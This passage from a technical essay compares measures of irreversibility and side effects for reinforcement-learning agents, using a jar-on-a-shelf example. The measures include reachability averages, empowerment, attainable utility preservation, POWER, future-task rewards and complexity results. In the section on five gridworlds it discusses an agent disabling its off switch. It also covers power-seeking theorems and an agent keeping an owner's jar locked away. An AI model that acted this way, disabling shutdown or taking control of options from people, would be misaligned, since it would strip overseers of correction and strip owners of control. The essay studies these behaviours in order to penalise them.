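Suppose a programmer gives the agent a second "drop" action at the table, one for each hand, with exactly the same result for the jar. The step-random equation becomes Q = 1/4 + Q/4, so Q falls from 1/2 to 1/3. F falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The best-policy value stays at 1, because repeating an entry in a list does not change its maximum. Duplicating other actions gives different errors:

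| Actions at the table | Best policy | Step-random | Fixed-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, put back, drop | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| with a second "drop" | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| with a second "put back" | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| with a second "stay" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In general, with b actions that return the jar, l that lose it and w that wait, Q is b/(b + l) and F is b/(b + l + w). These changes affect only how the programmer has described the agent's actions, not what the agent can do to the jar.

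Merging identical actions before averaging would fix the problem in the table above, but real controllers have near-duplicate actions instead. A robot arm that can release its grip at any of a thousand heights has a thousand ways to drop a jar, all with slightly different results, and perhaps a handful of ways to set it down safely on the shelf. Someone has to decide which of those releases count as the same action, and the average depends on that decision, because weighting policies equally is neutral only relative to a particular list of them.

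### Long repairs

The averages also shrink quickly as repairs get longer. Suppose a repair takes n steps, and each step offers two actions, only one of which is right. If no mistake can be undone, both averages are 2^−n. This is 1/1024 for a ten-step repair and about 1/1,000,000 for a twenty-step repair, although an agent that knows the procedure succeeds every time.

If an error leaves the state unchanged, so that the agent can try again, the averages differ. The step-random agent needs two attempts per step on average and finishes with probability 1. A fixed policy that contains an error repeats it forever, so F is still 2^−n. Discounting also lowers the step-random value, but much less. With g = 0.9, each step contributes a factor of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, which gives 0.13 for ten steps, compared with 0.35 for the best policy.

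In an intermediate case, an error sends the agent back to the beginning of the repair. The step-random agent still finishes with probability 1, because none of its actions is irreversible, but it takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps on average, which is about two million for a twenty-step repair. Without discounting, the step-random average is therefore 1 both for a repair that takes a few dozen steps and for one that most agents would not last long enough to finish. With any realistic discounting, the value of the second repair drops to practically 0.

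The shrinkage limits what anyone can infer from a randomly acting agent. If a policy gives every action a probability of at least ρ in every state, it follows the best K-step route by luck with probability at least ρ^K. Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from recorded behavior and prove that their estimate is at least ρ^K/2 times the probability of returning within K steps under the best policy. For an agent that has four actions and acts at random one time in ten, ρ is 0.025, and the bound for a five-step repair is about five in a billion. The bound implies that if the estimate is below ρ^K/2, no policy is certain to undo the action within K steps. But for long repairs this threshold is so low that no feasible amount of data would show whether the estimate is below it.

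So the averages have the opposite fault to R. The best-policy value does not distinguish an expert's twenty-step restoration from putting a jar back on a shelf. The fixed-policy average barely distinguishes that restoration from damage that nothing can undo, and the same is true of the step-random average when errors are final. Most real repairs, such as restoring a database from backups, need many specific steps in a row.

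### Every average is equivalent to some single policy

With discounting, averaging over all policies is no less arbitrary than choosing one. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by its discounted state occupancy, the fraction of time it spends in each state when a visit at step t has weight (1 − g)g^t. They use a known result that any weighted average of such occupancies is the occupancy of some policy that depends only on the current state. Drawing a policy from any distribution and following it throughout therefore produces the same discounted visit frequencies as following a single, fixed stochastic policy.

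Visit frequencies are not yet probabilities of return, since an agent might visit the shelf many times. Making the target absorbing closes the gap. If the agent stays on the shelf for ever once it arrives, and it arrives at step N, its discounted fraction of time there is

(1 − g)(g^N + g^(N+1) + ...) = g^N,

which is the quantity that discounted reachability averages. The change doesn't affect how the agent gets to the shelf in the first place. For any start and target, the discounted fixed-policy average is therefore the reachability of that target under one random policy.

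In the jar example this policy is easy to find. With g = 0.9, the discounted fixed-policy average for the return from table to shelf is 0.9/3 = 0.3. The policies that stay contribute 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 discounted choices of "stay", while the others contribute one choice each before the jar leaves the table. Of every twelve choices made at the table, ten are "stay", one is "put back" and one is "drop". A single policy with those proportions returns the jar with discounted value

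(0.9 · 1/12) / (1 − 0.9 · 10/12) = 0.075/0.25 = 0.3,

the same as the average.

A designer who averages over policies is therefore choosing a single random policy without examining it, and in this case that policy dithers five times out of six. The equivalent policy can differ for each start, target and discount factor, because the theorem guarantees a match only for one starting distribution in one environment, and making a different target absorbing changes the environment.

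The equivalence holds only with discounting. Without it, if the only actions are "stay" and "put back", the fixed-policy average is 1/2. No policy that uses the same probabilities at every step can match this, because it returns the jar with probability 0 if it never puts the jar back and with probability 1 otherwise. A policy that can change over time can match it by tossing a coin at the first step, then putting the jar back on heads and staying forever on tails.

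### How published measures choose the weights

Published measures that average irreversibility over policies are rare. Rahaman and colleagues come closest. They look for a function h that gives each state a number and tends to rise over time, so that, for example, states with more broken vases get higher values. For a given policy, they choose h to maximize its average increase per step, with a term that keeps h from growing without limit. They use the difference h(y) − h(x) to measure how much more easily the agent gets from x to y than back, and subtract it from the reward when it is positive.

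The result depends on which policy generates the data. In data from a kintsugi expert, who repairs broken pottery, broken vases come before intact ones, so the function gives them lower values. Rahaman and colleagues propose averaging the objective over all policies with uniform weights, because the vast majority of policies are unlikely to turn a broken vase into an intact one. They call this infeasible for most interesting applications and use a single uniformly random policy instead. They consider its clumsiness an advantage, because a repair like the kintsugi expert's is too complex to happen by chance.

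That substitution changes the quantity. The policies can themselves be random, so a uniform draw picks fixed action probabilities for each state. For the ordinary jar on the table, this gives a return probability of 1/2, the same as the step-random average, because "put back" and "drop" are equally likely to get the higher probability. If putting the jar back worked only half the time and otherwise left it on the table, the average over random policies would be 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.39, and the step-random value would be 1/3. For the ordinary jar, drawing only from deterministic policies would give 1/3 instead of 1/2. The average therefore depends on which policies are included, so a complete definition has to specify them.

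Their measure has a clear advantage over relative reachability because breaking a hundred vases scores about a hundred times as much as breaking one, whereas the relative reachability penalty barely grows after the first few. However, a difference of zero does not prove that a change is reversible, since two states with no route between them can have the same h. Grinsztajn and colleagues add that a random policy may never visit the interesting parts of a large environment, so the function learns nothing about them. They train their own estimator on the agent's behavior as it learns. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also uses the agent's experience to maintain a running estimate of reversibility over K steps. In both cases, the weights come from the policies the agent followed during training. This is closer to the original question of what this agent would do, but it makes the answer depend on one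 training run.

Another option is to weight policies by their simplicity. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, uses this to measure an environment's difficulty and does not discuss reversibility. He writes each policy as a program, compresses the program to estimate the policy's complexity, and then looks at how much reward the policies of each complexity collect. An environment counts as easy if many simple policies do well in it.

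Such weights would reduce both defects when applied to repairs. Renaming or duplicating actions changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, so the weights would change by a bounded factor. A twenty-step repair that repeats one action has a short program and would keep a substantial weight. An arbitrary sequence of twenty left and right turns takes about twenty bits to write down, so it would still get a weight of roughly one in a million. That low weight seems reasonable for a repair that nobody would find without instructions. However, the exact shortest program is not computable, and any estimate depends on the programming language.

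### Empowerment chooses its own weights

Empowerment avoids the choice of weights by maximizing over them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general measure of how much control an agent has, with no particular task in mind. The agent draws a sequence of n actions from some distribution, carries it out and then reads its sensors. The mutual information between the sequence and the reading is the number of bits that the reading reveals, on average, about which sequence the agent carried out. Empowerment is the largest value that any distribution over sequences can achieve:

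E_n = max over p(a₁...a_n) of I(a₁...a_n; s_n),

where s_n is the sensor reading after n steps. In a deterministic environment this comes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

If the sensors show the state of the jar, the agent can produce three different readings whether the jar is on the shelf or the table, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in both places. Once the jar is broken, every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0. As with R, carrying the jar to the table causes no loss, but breaking it removes all of the agent's control.

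The maximization also removes the two defects of the averages. With a second "drop" at the table, equal weights on the four actions would give 1.5 bits. The best distribution gives the two drops a joint weight of 1/3, which restores 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect on the sensors as a single "logical action". In their example, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right only if the agent perceives its hands and not just the page. Long repairs also keep their full value if n is large enough to fit the whole repair, because a sensor reading that only one action sequence in a million produces counts as much as any other.

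Uncertain outcomes lower empowerment but don't reduce it to zero. For the slippery jar, which breaks one time in ten when the agent tries to put it back, one-step empowerment at the table is about 1.43 bits instead of 1.58. The original definition is limited in such environments because the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance and can't react to what happens along the way. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Capdepuy (2011) with a version in which the agent can react.

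The weights from the maximization don't predict the agent's behavior. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, stresses that the distribution that attains the maximum differs from the one an empowerment-seeking agent follows. Empowerment therefore describes what the agent could do, as R does, and doesn't answer the question that motivated the averages. It also depends on the agent's sensors, so it can miss damage. If the agent can't see the floor behind the table, a jar it breaks there may look the same to it as one it put down there intact.

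The more serious objection, from the swapped vases, is that empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. Krakovna and colleagues also object that rewarding the agent for high empowerment would give it a reason to interfere with other people's irreversible actions, and they don't see how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this.

The objection about swaps is weaker when the designer compares the current state with the one just before the action. In a deterministic environment where the agent can always stay put, and with a long enough horizon, every state it can reach after an action was already reachable before. An irreversible action can only shrink that set, so empowerment falls. Swaps go unnoticed when the baseline is a state that the agent can no longer reach and that doesn't lead to its present one, as with the two vases, or when the horizon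 is short. For example, suppose the agent can push the shards of the broken jar into any of eight recognizable piles in one step. One-step empowerment is then 3 bits with the jar broken and 1.58 bits with it on the shelf, so smashing the jar counts as an improvement.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this problem for assistants that try to empower a person. Such an assistant can prefer an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to all of their possible goals, even when another interface would let them attain every goal. In simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment and a measure of goal attainment were correlated, but they agreed on the best state about half the time.

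## Averaging over goals

An agent that acts at random rarely completes a long repair because it isn't pursuing a goal. Averaging over goals instead considers the best policy for each of many reward functions. The designer draws the reward functions, computes V_R(s) for each one, and averages the results. V_R(s) is the largest expected discounted total of reward R that any policy can collect from state s. Because it is a maximum over policies, listing the action "drop" twice doesn't change it. When the discount factor g is close to 1, needing even twenty steps to restore an object barely lowers V_R(s) for a goal that requires the object. The designer still has to choose weights, but for goals instead of policies.

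### The attainable utility penalty

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch the agent and correct the reward. A mistake does little harm if the agent can still do well under the corrected reward. Nobody knows that reward in advance, so the agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the right one.

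Let Q_i(s,a) be the best total for auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses

Penalty(s,a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|,

Scale(s) = Σ over i of Q_i(s,∅),

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s),

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparison with ∅ at each step is the stepwise inaction baseline. Dividing by the scale, which requires positive auxiliary rewards, makes the units of those rewards irrelevant and gives λ a concrete meaning: it is the cost of an action that destroys the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. In the gridworlds where the agent earned 1 for a goal square that also ended the episode, its net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished.

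In the jar example, suppose many auxiliary rewards each give the three states independent random values between 0 and 1. With g close to 1, the best policy for each reward settles in the best state it can reach. Its average reward per step is 3/4 while the jar is intact (the mean of the largest of three draws) and 1/2 once it is broken. The penalty for dropping the jar is therefore λ · (3/4 − 1/2)/(3/4) = λ/3, and the penalty for carrying it to the table is almost zero. With g = 0.9 the penalties are about 0.32λ and 0.04λ. With g = 0.5 they are 0.24λ and 0.15λ, because an agent that values only the next few steps has strong preferences about its current state. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where low discount factors led to large penalties for ordinary movement.

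### Five gridworlds and what they test

Turner and colleagues gave their agents thirty random auxiliary rewards, with g = 0.996 and λ = 0.67, and tested them in five gridworlds, where an agent fails if it causes the side effect. Options is the puzzle with the box and the corner, and Offset is the vase on the belt. Correction is the Survival gridworld, where the agent has two steps to disable the off switch. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and in Interference, the agent can block a pallet on its way to a person.

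| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, planning with a model | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, learning without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, ordinary inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
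| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The agent without a model fails Correction because it compares only one step. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. If the agent does nothing now, the best policy for that reward will disable the switch at the next step, so the values of disabling it now and doing nothing differ by only 1. Comparing disabling with an actual shutdown would give a difference of 1/(1 − g), or 250. The planning agents come closer to this comparison by predicting what happens if they take an action and then do nothing for several steps.

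The two failures of relative reachability do not show that goals are a better basis than states. The relative reachability agent used the ordinary inaction baseline and counted only losses, and each choice caused the same failure when Turner and colleagues built it into AUP. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. AUP does have a practical advantage, because it needs only one value function per auxiliary reward, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

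Surprisingly, five random rewards were enough, which Turner and colleagues take as evidence that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Counting may explain part of this. With independent random rewards, every state is equally likely to be the best one for a goal. If the agent can reach and stay in any state, an action that cuts off a share of the states also removes the best state for the same share of goals, on average. Dropping the jar does this to two goals in three, which matches its relative reachability penalty of 2/3. Five random goals would fail to detect the damage only if "broken" were the best state for all five, which has a probability of 1/243.

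### When goals reduce to states

The two measures share a common form. Krakovna and colleagues write both as

d(x; b) = Σ over i of w_i · f(V_i(b) − V_i(x)),

where w_i is the weight of goal i, and f either keeps only losses or takes the absolute value. Attainable utility becomes relative reachability when there is one reward function per state, paying 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect each reward only once. If the agent arrives after N steps, its total is then g^N, so V_i is the best-policy reachability R of state i. The function f must also keep only losses.

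The "only once" condition matters because the agent can stay in some states longer than in others. With g = 0.9, an agent rewarded at every step the jar is on the shelf gets up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. In the jar example, repeated rewards multiply every value by 10, which rescaling removes. But if "jar in mid-air" were a separate state that the agent could pass through but not stay in, that goal would have a value of at most 1, and goals about lasting states would have ten times as much influence.

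### POWER

Instead of comparing two states goal by goal, a designer can give each state a single number. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from it:

POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g · E[V_R(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and rescale because V_R would otherwise grow without limit as g approaches 1.

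In the jar example, let each state's reward be an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and let M be the largest of the three. From the shelf, the best policy collects R(shelf) now, moves to the state with reward M and stays there. It therefore collects gM + g²M + ... = gM/(1 − g) after the first step, and the formula turns this into the average of M. The largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so:

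| State | States the agent can settle in | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 3 | 3/4 |
| Table | 3 | 3/4 |
| Broken | 1 | 1/2 |

These values hold at every discount factor g, because the agent reaches each available state in one step and can stay in it. The penalty for carrying the jar is therefore exactly 0, compared with 0.03 under discounted relative reachability. A small risk to the jar also adds little penalty. If putting it back breaks it one time in ten, the table's POWER falls only from 0.75 to about 0.74 with g near 1, because for most goals under which the shelf is best, the agent can accept the risk or settle for another state.

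POWER, like best-policy reachability, has the weakness of assuming that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues note that a person could win the lottery by picking the right numbers, but nobody would say she has the power to win it. They therefore also define POWER relative to the policies an agent actually knows. In their example, the agent can go left to a choice of two final states or right to a choice of three, but two of the three on the right require specific actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. The right side has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that hasn't found the hidden actions can reach only one final state on the right, so its POWER there falls to 1/2 and the left side gives it more power.

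Averaging over goals is informative only if the agent's behavior depends on the goal. A random policy, unlike the best one, behaves the same way whatever the goal. With independent uniform rewards, it averages 1/2 from every state, so the broken jar gets the same score as the intact one.

### Rewarding future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a reason to care about goals the agent doesn't currently have: people may want it to do something else later in the same environment. Breaking a vase prevents any later task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an additional reward

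r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ over i of F(i) · V_i(s),

where future task i is to reach a particular state, F(i) is its probability, V_i(s) is its best-policy reachability and β is a weight. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − g before that, as if each step had a 1 − g chance of being the last. F is uniform over all states. If F instead put all its weight on the starting state, this would be the ordinary reward for staying able to return there.

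The imaginary second agent, which starts from the baseline state and must also reach the goal before the real one gets credit, removes the incentive to interfere. With g = 0.9, the sums for the jar, before multiplying by β and D, are:

| What happens by default | What the agent does | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar stays on the shelf | leaves it there | 0.93 | 0.93 |
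| Jar stays on the shelf | breaks it | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Jar falls and breaks | lets it fall | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Jar falls and breaks | catches it and puts it on the table | 0.93 | 0.30 |

If the jar breaks by default, the second agent can never get it to the shelf or the table. The real agent therefore gets no reward for those tasks and has no reason to catch the jar. It still has a strong reason not to break a jar that would have stayed intact. The remaining difference of 0.03 in favor of letting the jar fall is the small offsetting incentive of discounted relative reachability.

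In practice, the agent's reward for future tasks came from a random sample of ten tasks. Krakovna and colleagues expect single-state tasks to cover more complicated ones, since an agent that preserves each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. They leave open whether designers should learn the distribution F from people.

### Do most goals favor an intact vase?

Turner and colleagues also use these averages to predict behavior. One of their theorems suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it leaves the agent with strictly fewer options. To define "most" goals, they take a reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. An inequality holds for most goals if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffled versions satisfy it as reverse it. Suppose the jar's three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. "Broken"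 gets the 3 in two of the six arrangements, so an agent that starts with the jar on the shelf breaks it in those two cases and keeps it intact in the other four.

The same device supports the objection that most goals do not favor preserving the vase. Swapping the reward of each state in which the vase is intact with that of the matching state in which it is broken turns any goal that favors an intact vase into one that favors a broken vase. Each goal on one side therefore has a partner on the other, and the goals that the swap leaves unchanged do not depend on the vase's condition.

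Turner's reply concerns the first step rather than the final outcome. An agent that leaves the vase alone can still break it later, but one that breaks it now cannot restore it. Permuting the rewards can therefore turn goals for which breaking the vase immediately is best into goals for which waiting is best. Because waiting leaves more options, there are also some goals for which waiting is best that have no counterpart among the goals for which immediate breaking is best.

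A small example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a room has a near spot and a far spot, and a vase stands between the door and the near spot. The agent can walk round the vase or through it, and either way reaches the near spot in one step. After that it can stay put or switch spots, and if the vase is still intact it can break it during the same step. Including the vase, there are four states in which the agent can settle. Give them independent uniform rewards and let g be close to 1:

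| Best state | Share of goals | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Near or far, vase intact | 1/2 | round the vase |
| Near, vase broken | 1/4 | through the vase |
| Far, vase broken | 1/4 | round it for half of these goals, through it for the other half |

In the last row, both routes take two steps, so the choice depends on which version of the near spot has the higher reward. For five in eight goals, the agent walks around the vase at first, but for half of all goals, the vase ends up broken.

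Even the final share depends on the state description. The broken jar is best for only 1/3 of draws because two of the three states have the jar intact. If the description recorded only whether the jar was intact, the share would be 1/2. If the agent could arrange the shards in eight piles and each counted as a state, the share would be 8/10. With g near 1, however, the intact jar would still have more POWER, 10/11 against 8/9. Turner and colleagues prove that an action leading to higher POWER need not be optimal for most goals. In their counterexample, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of draws. The first action can lead to three final states, but the second reaches two of them sooner.

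The 1/3 describes three states with independent, identically distributed rewards, so it does not show that agents in general will spare jars or that a jar is worth preserving. It also has no bearing on whether a penalty is appropriate. In the two thirds of draws where an intact state has the highest reward, dropping the jar is a permanent loss. In the other third, waiting only delays the reward, because the agent can drop the jar at any time. Breaking something irreversibly can therefore lower the average even when breaking it is best for most goals, as with the eight piles.

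*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes the use of such theorems to predict that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The gap between the two claims is a serious problem for predicting behavior, but a measure of irreversibility needs only the first claim, because it concerns what the agent could still achieve.

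### What the choice of rewards decides

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what probability distribution over goals to use when nothing is known about the agent's goals. He requires that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance. Independent uniform rewards meet both conditions. He also proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's actual goals.

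That limit applies to the swapped vases, where the agent saves the second vase and breaks the first. Whichever vase survives, the agent can settle in two states, so with independent uniform rewards POWER is 2/3 and the swap incurs no penalty. A reward distribution that favors one vase would rank the outcomes, but only because someone built in that preference. Attainable utility does detect the swap because it takes absolute differences before averaging, which gives an average difference of 1/6 per goal.

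The distribution also decides how the penalty grows with the damage. Take ten vases that the agent can break one at a time, and ignore the time this takes. The table gives the average reward per step that an agent loses with the first vase and with the last:

| How the designer draws goals | Loss from the first vase | Loss from the tenth vase |
|---|---|---|
| One goal per state, worth 1 there and 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.001 |
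| Independent uniform reward for every state | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Independent weight per vase, from −1 to 1, paid while it is intact | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row is relative reachability, whose penalty barely rises after the first few vases. Giving every state an independent random reward has the opposite problem, because the penalty is too small for the first few vases. Breaking the first vase removes the best state for half of all goals, but among the 512 states that remain there is nearly always one almost as good. Random rewards worked in the small gridworlds, but independent rewards for every state would barely penalize early damage in an environment with many independent objects.

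In the third row the penalty is proportional to the damage. For any given vase, half of these goals assign it a negative weight and lose nothing when it breaks, because the agent could have broken it anyway. The other half lose 0.5 on average. To get this result, the designer has to know that vases are the things to count, and a general measure was supposed to remove the need for such knowledge. The choice of distribution can also make the measure useless. If every goal rewarded only the broken jar, breaking it would incur no penalty. If rewards could depend on a log of everything the agent had done, even putting the jar back would leave some goals out of reach.

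As an intermediate solution for larger environments, Turner and colleagues suggest training the agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make things with the equipment, and using the value functions from those tasks as the auxiliary set. The agent would then be penalized for anything that affects those abilities, without a separate rule for each kind of damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* goes further and allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of the Q-values. Both options give the designer more control over what the penalty covers, but also make the designer more responsible for any omissions.

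### Whose options

These measures all average over what the agent can achieve, but options are worth preserving because people may want to use them. An action can affect the agent's options and people's options differently. Suppose the agent locks the jar in a cupboard and keeps the only key. If we count the cupboard as a fourth state, the agent can still reach every state, so its POWER stays at 4/5 when g is near 1. The owner can no longer change the jar's state if the agent won't open the cupboard for her, and the same calculation then gives her a POWER of 1/2, the value for a broken jar. Attainable utility would penalize the agent only for the short delay in getting the jar out again. Conversely, an agent that wears out its gripper loses many options, although its owner may lose none.

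Penalizing gains as well as losses helps when the agent takes control by increasing its own abilities, as in Correction. It doesn't help with the cupboard, where the agent's abilities hardly change.

Some recent proposals measure people's options directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) counts the effective number of goals a person can reach, given her information, her cognitive abilities and how others behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from the discounted probability that a person attains each of her possible goals, using a model of how she would act if she had that goal. In the cupboard example, both measures would count the owner's loss. If only a kintsugi expert could repair a vase, they would also count it as lost to most owners, unless the owner could hire the expert.

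This approach replaces the best policy with a prediction of what a particular person would do, so its results depend on how good that prediction is. The designer also needs a set of possible human goals. *A Fair Objective* points out that statistical data about people's goals would mostly be enough, without data about what any individual wants. An option that matters to only a few people would then have little weight unless the designer gave it more.

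## How hard the measures are to compute

A person can work out these measures by hand for a jar with three states. In a larger environment, the amount of computation depends on the measure and on how the designer describes the environment. An explicit description lists every state and the possible outcomes of every action. A factored description lists variables, such as whether each vase in a room is broken, and each combination of their values is a state. A room with thirty vases needs thirty variables but has 2^30 states, or about a billion.

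Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description. Such an algorithm can examine every state many times if the description is explicit, but may not be able to examine every state even once if the description is factored.

### Best-policy reachability and the step-random average

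For an explicit description and a target state y, a linear program finds the best-policy reachability from all states at once. It chooses a number v(x) ≥ 0 for each state x so as to

minimize Σ over x of v(x),

subject to v(y) = 1 and

v(x) ≥ g · Σ over z of p(z | x, a) · v(z), for every x ≠ y and every action a.

The constraints keep v(x) at or above the value of each action available in x, and the minimization lowers v(x) until it equals the largest of these values. For the jar with the shelf as target and g = 0.9, the constraint for putting the jar back is v(table) ≥ 0.9, and the constraint for the broken state is v(broken) ≥ 0.9 · v(broken). The program therefore returns v(table) = 0.9 and v(broken) = 0. Without discounting, the minimization also rules out the extra solutions of the recursive equation by selecting the smallest one.

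Linear programming solves an MDP in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits in the probabilities, according to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013). *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) treats it as well known that the highest and lowest reachability probabilities can be computed in polynomial time.

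Relative reachability requires solving a separate linear program for each target state and computing |S|² values in total, one for each pair of states. An environment with 10,000 states has 10^8 pairs, which a computer can store. The room with thirty vases has about 10^18 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is intractable for environments more complex than gridworlds, because it compares all pairs of states.

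The step-random average is cheaper still, because it involves no maximization and the equations for one target form an ordinary linear system. With discounting, a single matrix inversion covers every target. Let P be the matrix of step-random transition probabilities and G = (I − gP)^−1, where I is the identity matrix. The entry G(x,y) is the expected discounted number of visits to y from x. Every visit happens at or after the first arrival, so

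Q(x;y) = G(x,y) / G(y,y).

With g = 0.9, this gives 3/7, or about 0.43, for the jar's return from the table to the shelf. Best-policy reachability has no such shortcut, because the best policy changes with the target.

### Why the fixed-policy average is harder

The fixed-policy average F is hard to compute because it has no recursion of the kind that works for R. It ranges over |A|^|S| deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions in each state. With four actions and 25 states there are about 10^15 policies, and a computer that evaluated a million per second would need about 36 years. The number of policies alone doesn't make F hard to compute, since R is a maximum over the same policies and the linear program never lists them.

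The jar example shows why F is hard to compute. Starting with the jar on the table, a random fixed policy breaks it with probability 4/9, because it may drop the jar there or put it back on the shelf and then drop it from the shelf. If the policy has just carried the jar from the shelf, the probability is only 1/3, because a fixed policy would carry it from the shelf every time, so putting it back would start an endless loop. The value at the table therefore depends on which states the agent has already passed through, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. If the agent can never return to a state after leaving it, this problem disappears and a simple recursion computes F in polynomial time.

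The relevant complexity class is #P. The better-known class NP consists of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a logical formula's variables satisfies it. #P consists of the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy the formula. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also yield one for every problem in NP, because counting the solutions shows whether any exist. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

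Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A simple path through a graph never visits the same point twice. A quick search finds a simple path between two points, but Leslie Valiant proved in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (1979) that counting all such paths is #P-complete, meaning it is #P-hard and belongs to #P.

The following derivation, which does not come from a published proof about F, shows that any fast method for F would count simple paths. Turn the graph into a deterministic environment by making each point a state and each arrow an action. Then add actions that do nothing until every state has exactly d of them. A fixed policy that visits a state twice before reaching the target will repeat the same loop forever, so it can only reach the target along a simple path. A simple path of length k passes through k states before the target,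 and a random policy picks the right action in all of them with probability 1/d^k. No policy follows two different paths from the same start, so the probabilities add up:

F_d(x;y) = Σ over k of N_k / d^k,

where N_k is the number of simple paths of length k from x to y.

In the jar example, there are two simple paths from the shelf to the broken state. One is to drop the jar, and the other is to carry it to the table and drop it there. With three actions per state, the formula gives 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. If the programmer adds a second "stay" action everywhere, it gives 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. Someone who knew only these two averages could recover the number of paths from the equations

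N_1/3 + N_2/9 = 4/9 and N_1/4 + N_2/16 = 5/16,

whose only solution is N_1 = N_2 = 1.

The same method works for any graph. With n states, a simple path has at most n − 1 steps, so n − 1 different values of d give a system of equations with a unique solution for all the N_k. The numbers in these equations are short enough that the system can be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for F would therefore count simple paths in polynomial time, which makes F #P-hard. Discounting doesn't make F easier to compute, because it only replaces 1/d^k with (g/d)^k.

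*Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2025) proves #P-hardness for a different reachability problem in MDPs, in which the target is a set of probability distributions over states.

Counting paths is still much faster than listing policies. On a 5 × 5 grid where the agent can move in four directions, there are 8,512 simple paths between opposite corners, compared with about 10^15 policies. But the number of paths rises to about 1.3 million on a 6 × 6 grid and 576 million on a 7 × 7 grid.

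The result also limits the usefulness of the single random policy that, with discounting, has the same return value as the average. A designer who knew that policy could compute F in polynomial time by solving a linear system, so finding the policy must also be #P-hard.

### Estimating the averages by sampling

A designer who can accept a small error doesn't need to count paths. She can draw n policies at random and record the share that reach y from x. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, says that

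P(error > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²).

A sample of 738 policies is enough to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many states the environment has. If outcomes are uncertain, one simulated run per policy is enough, provided each run ends in a definite success or failure.

The number of policies needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs of states estimated at once. If the designer divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among m pairs, the required number is ln(2m/0.05)/(2ε²), or about 4,422 for the 10^8 pairs in an environment with 10,000 states. The same policies can be used for every pair because the bound doesn't require the errors for different pairs to be independent.

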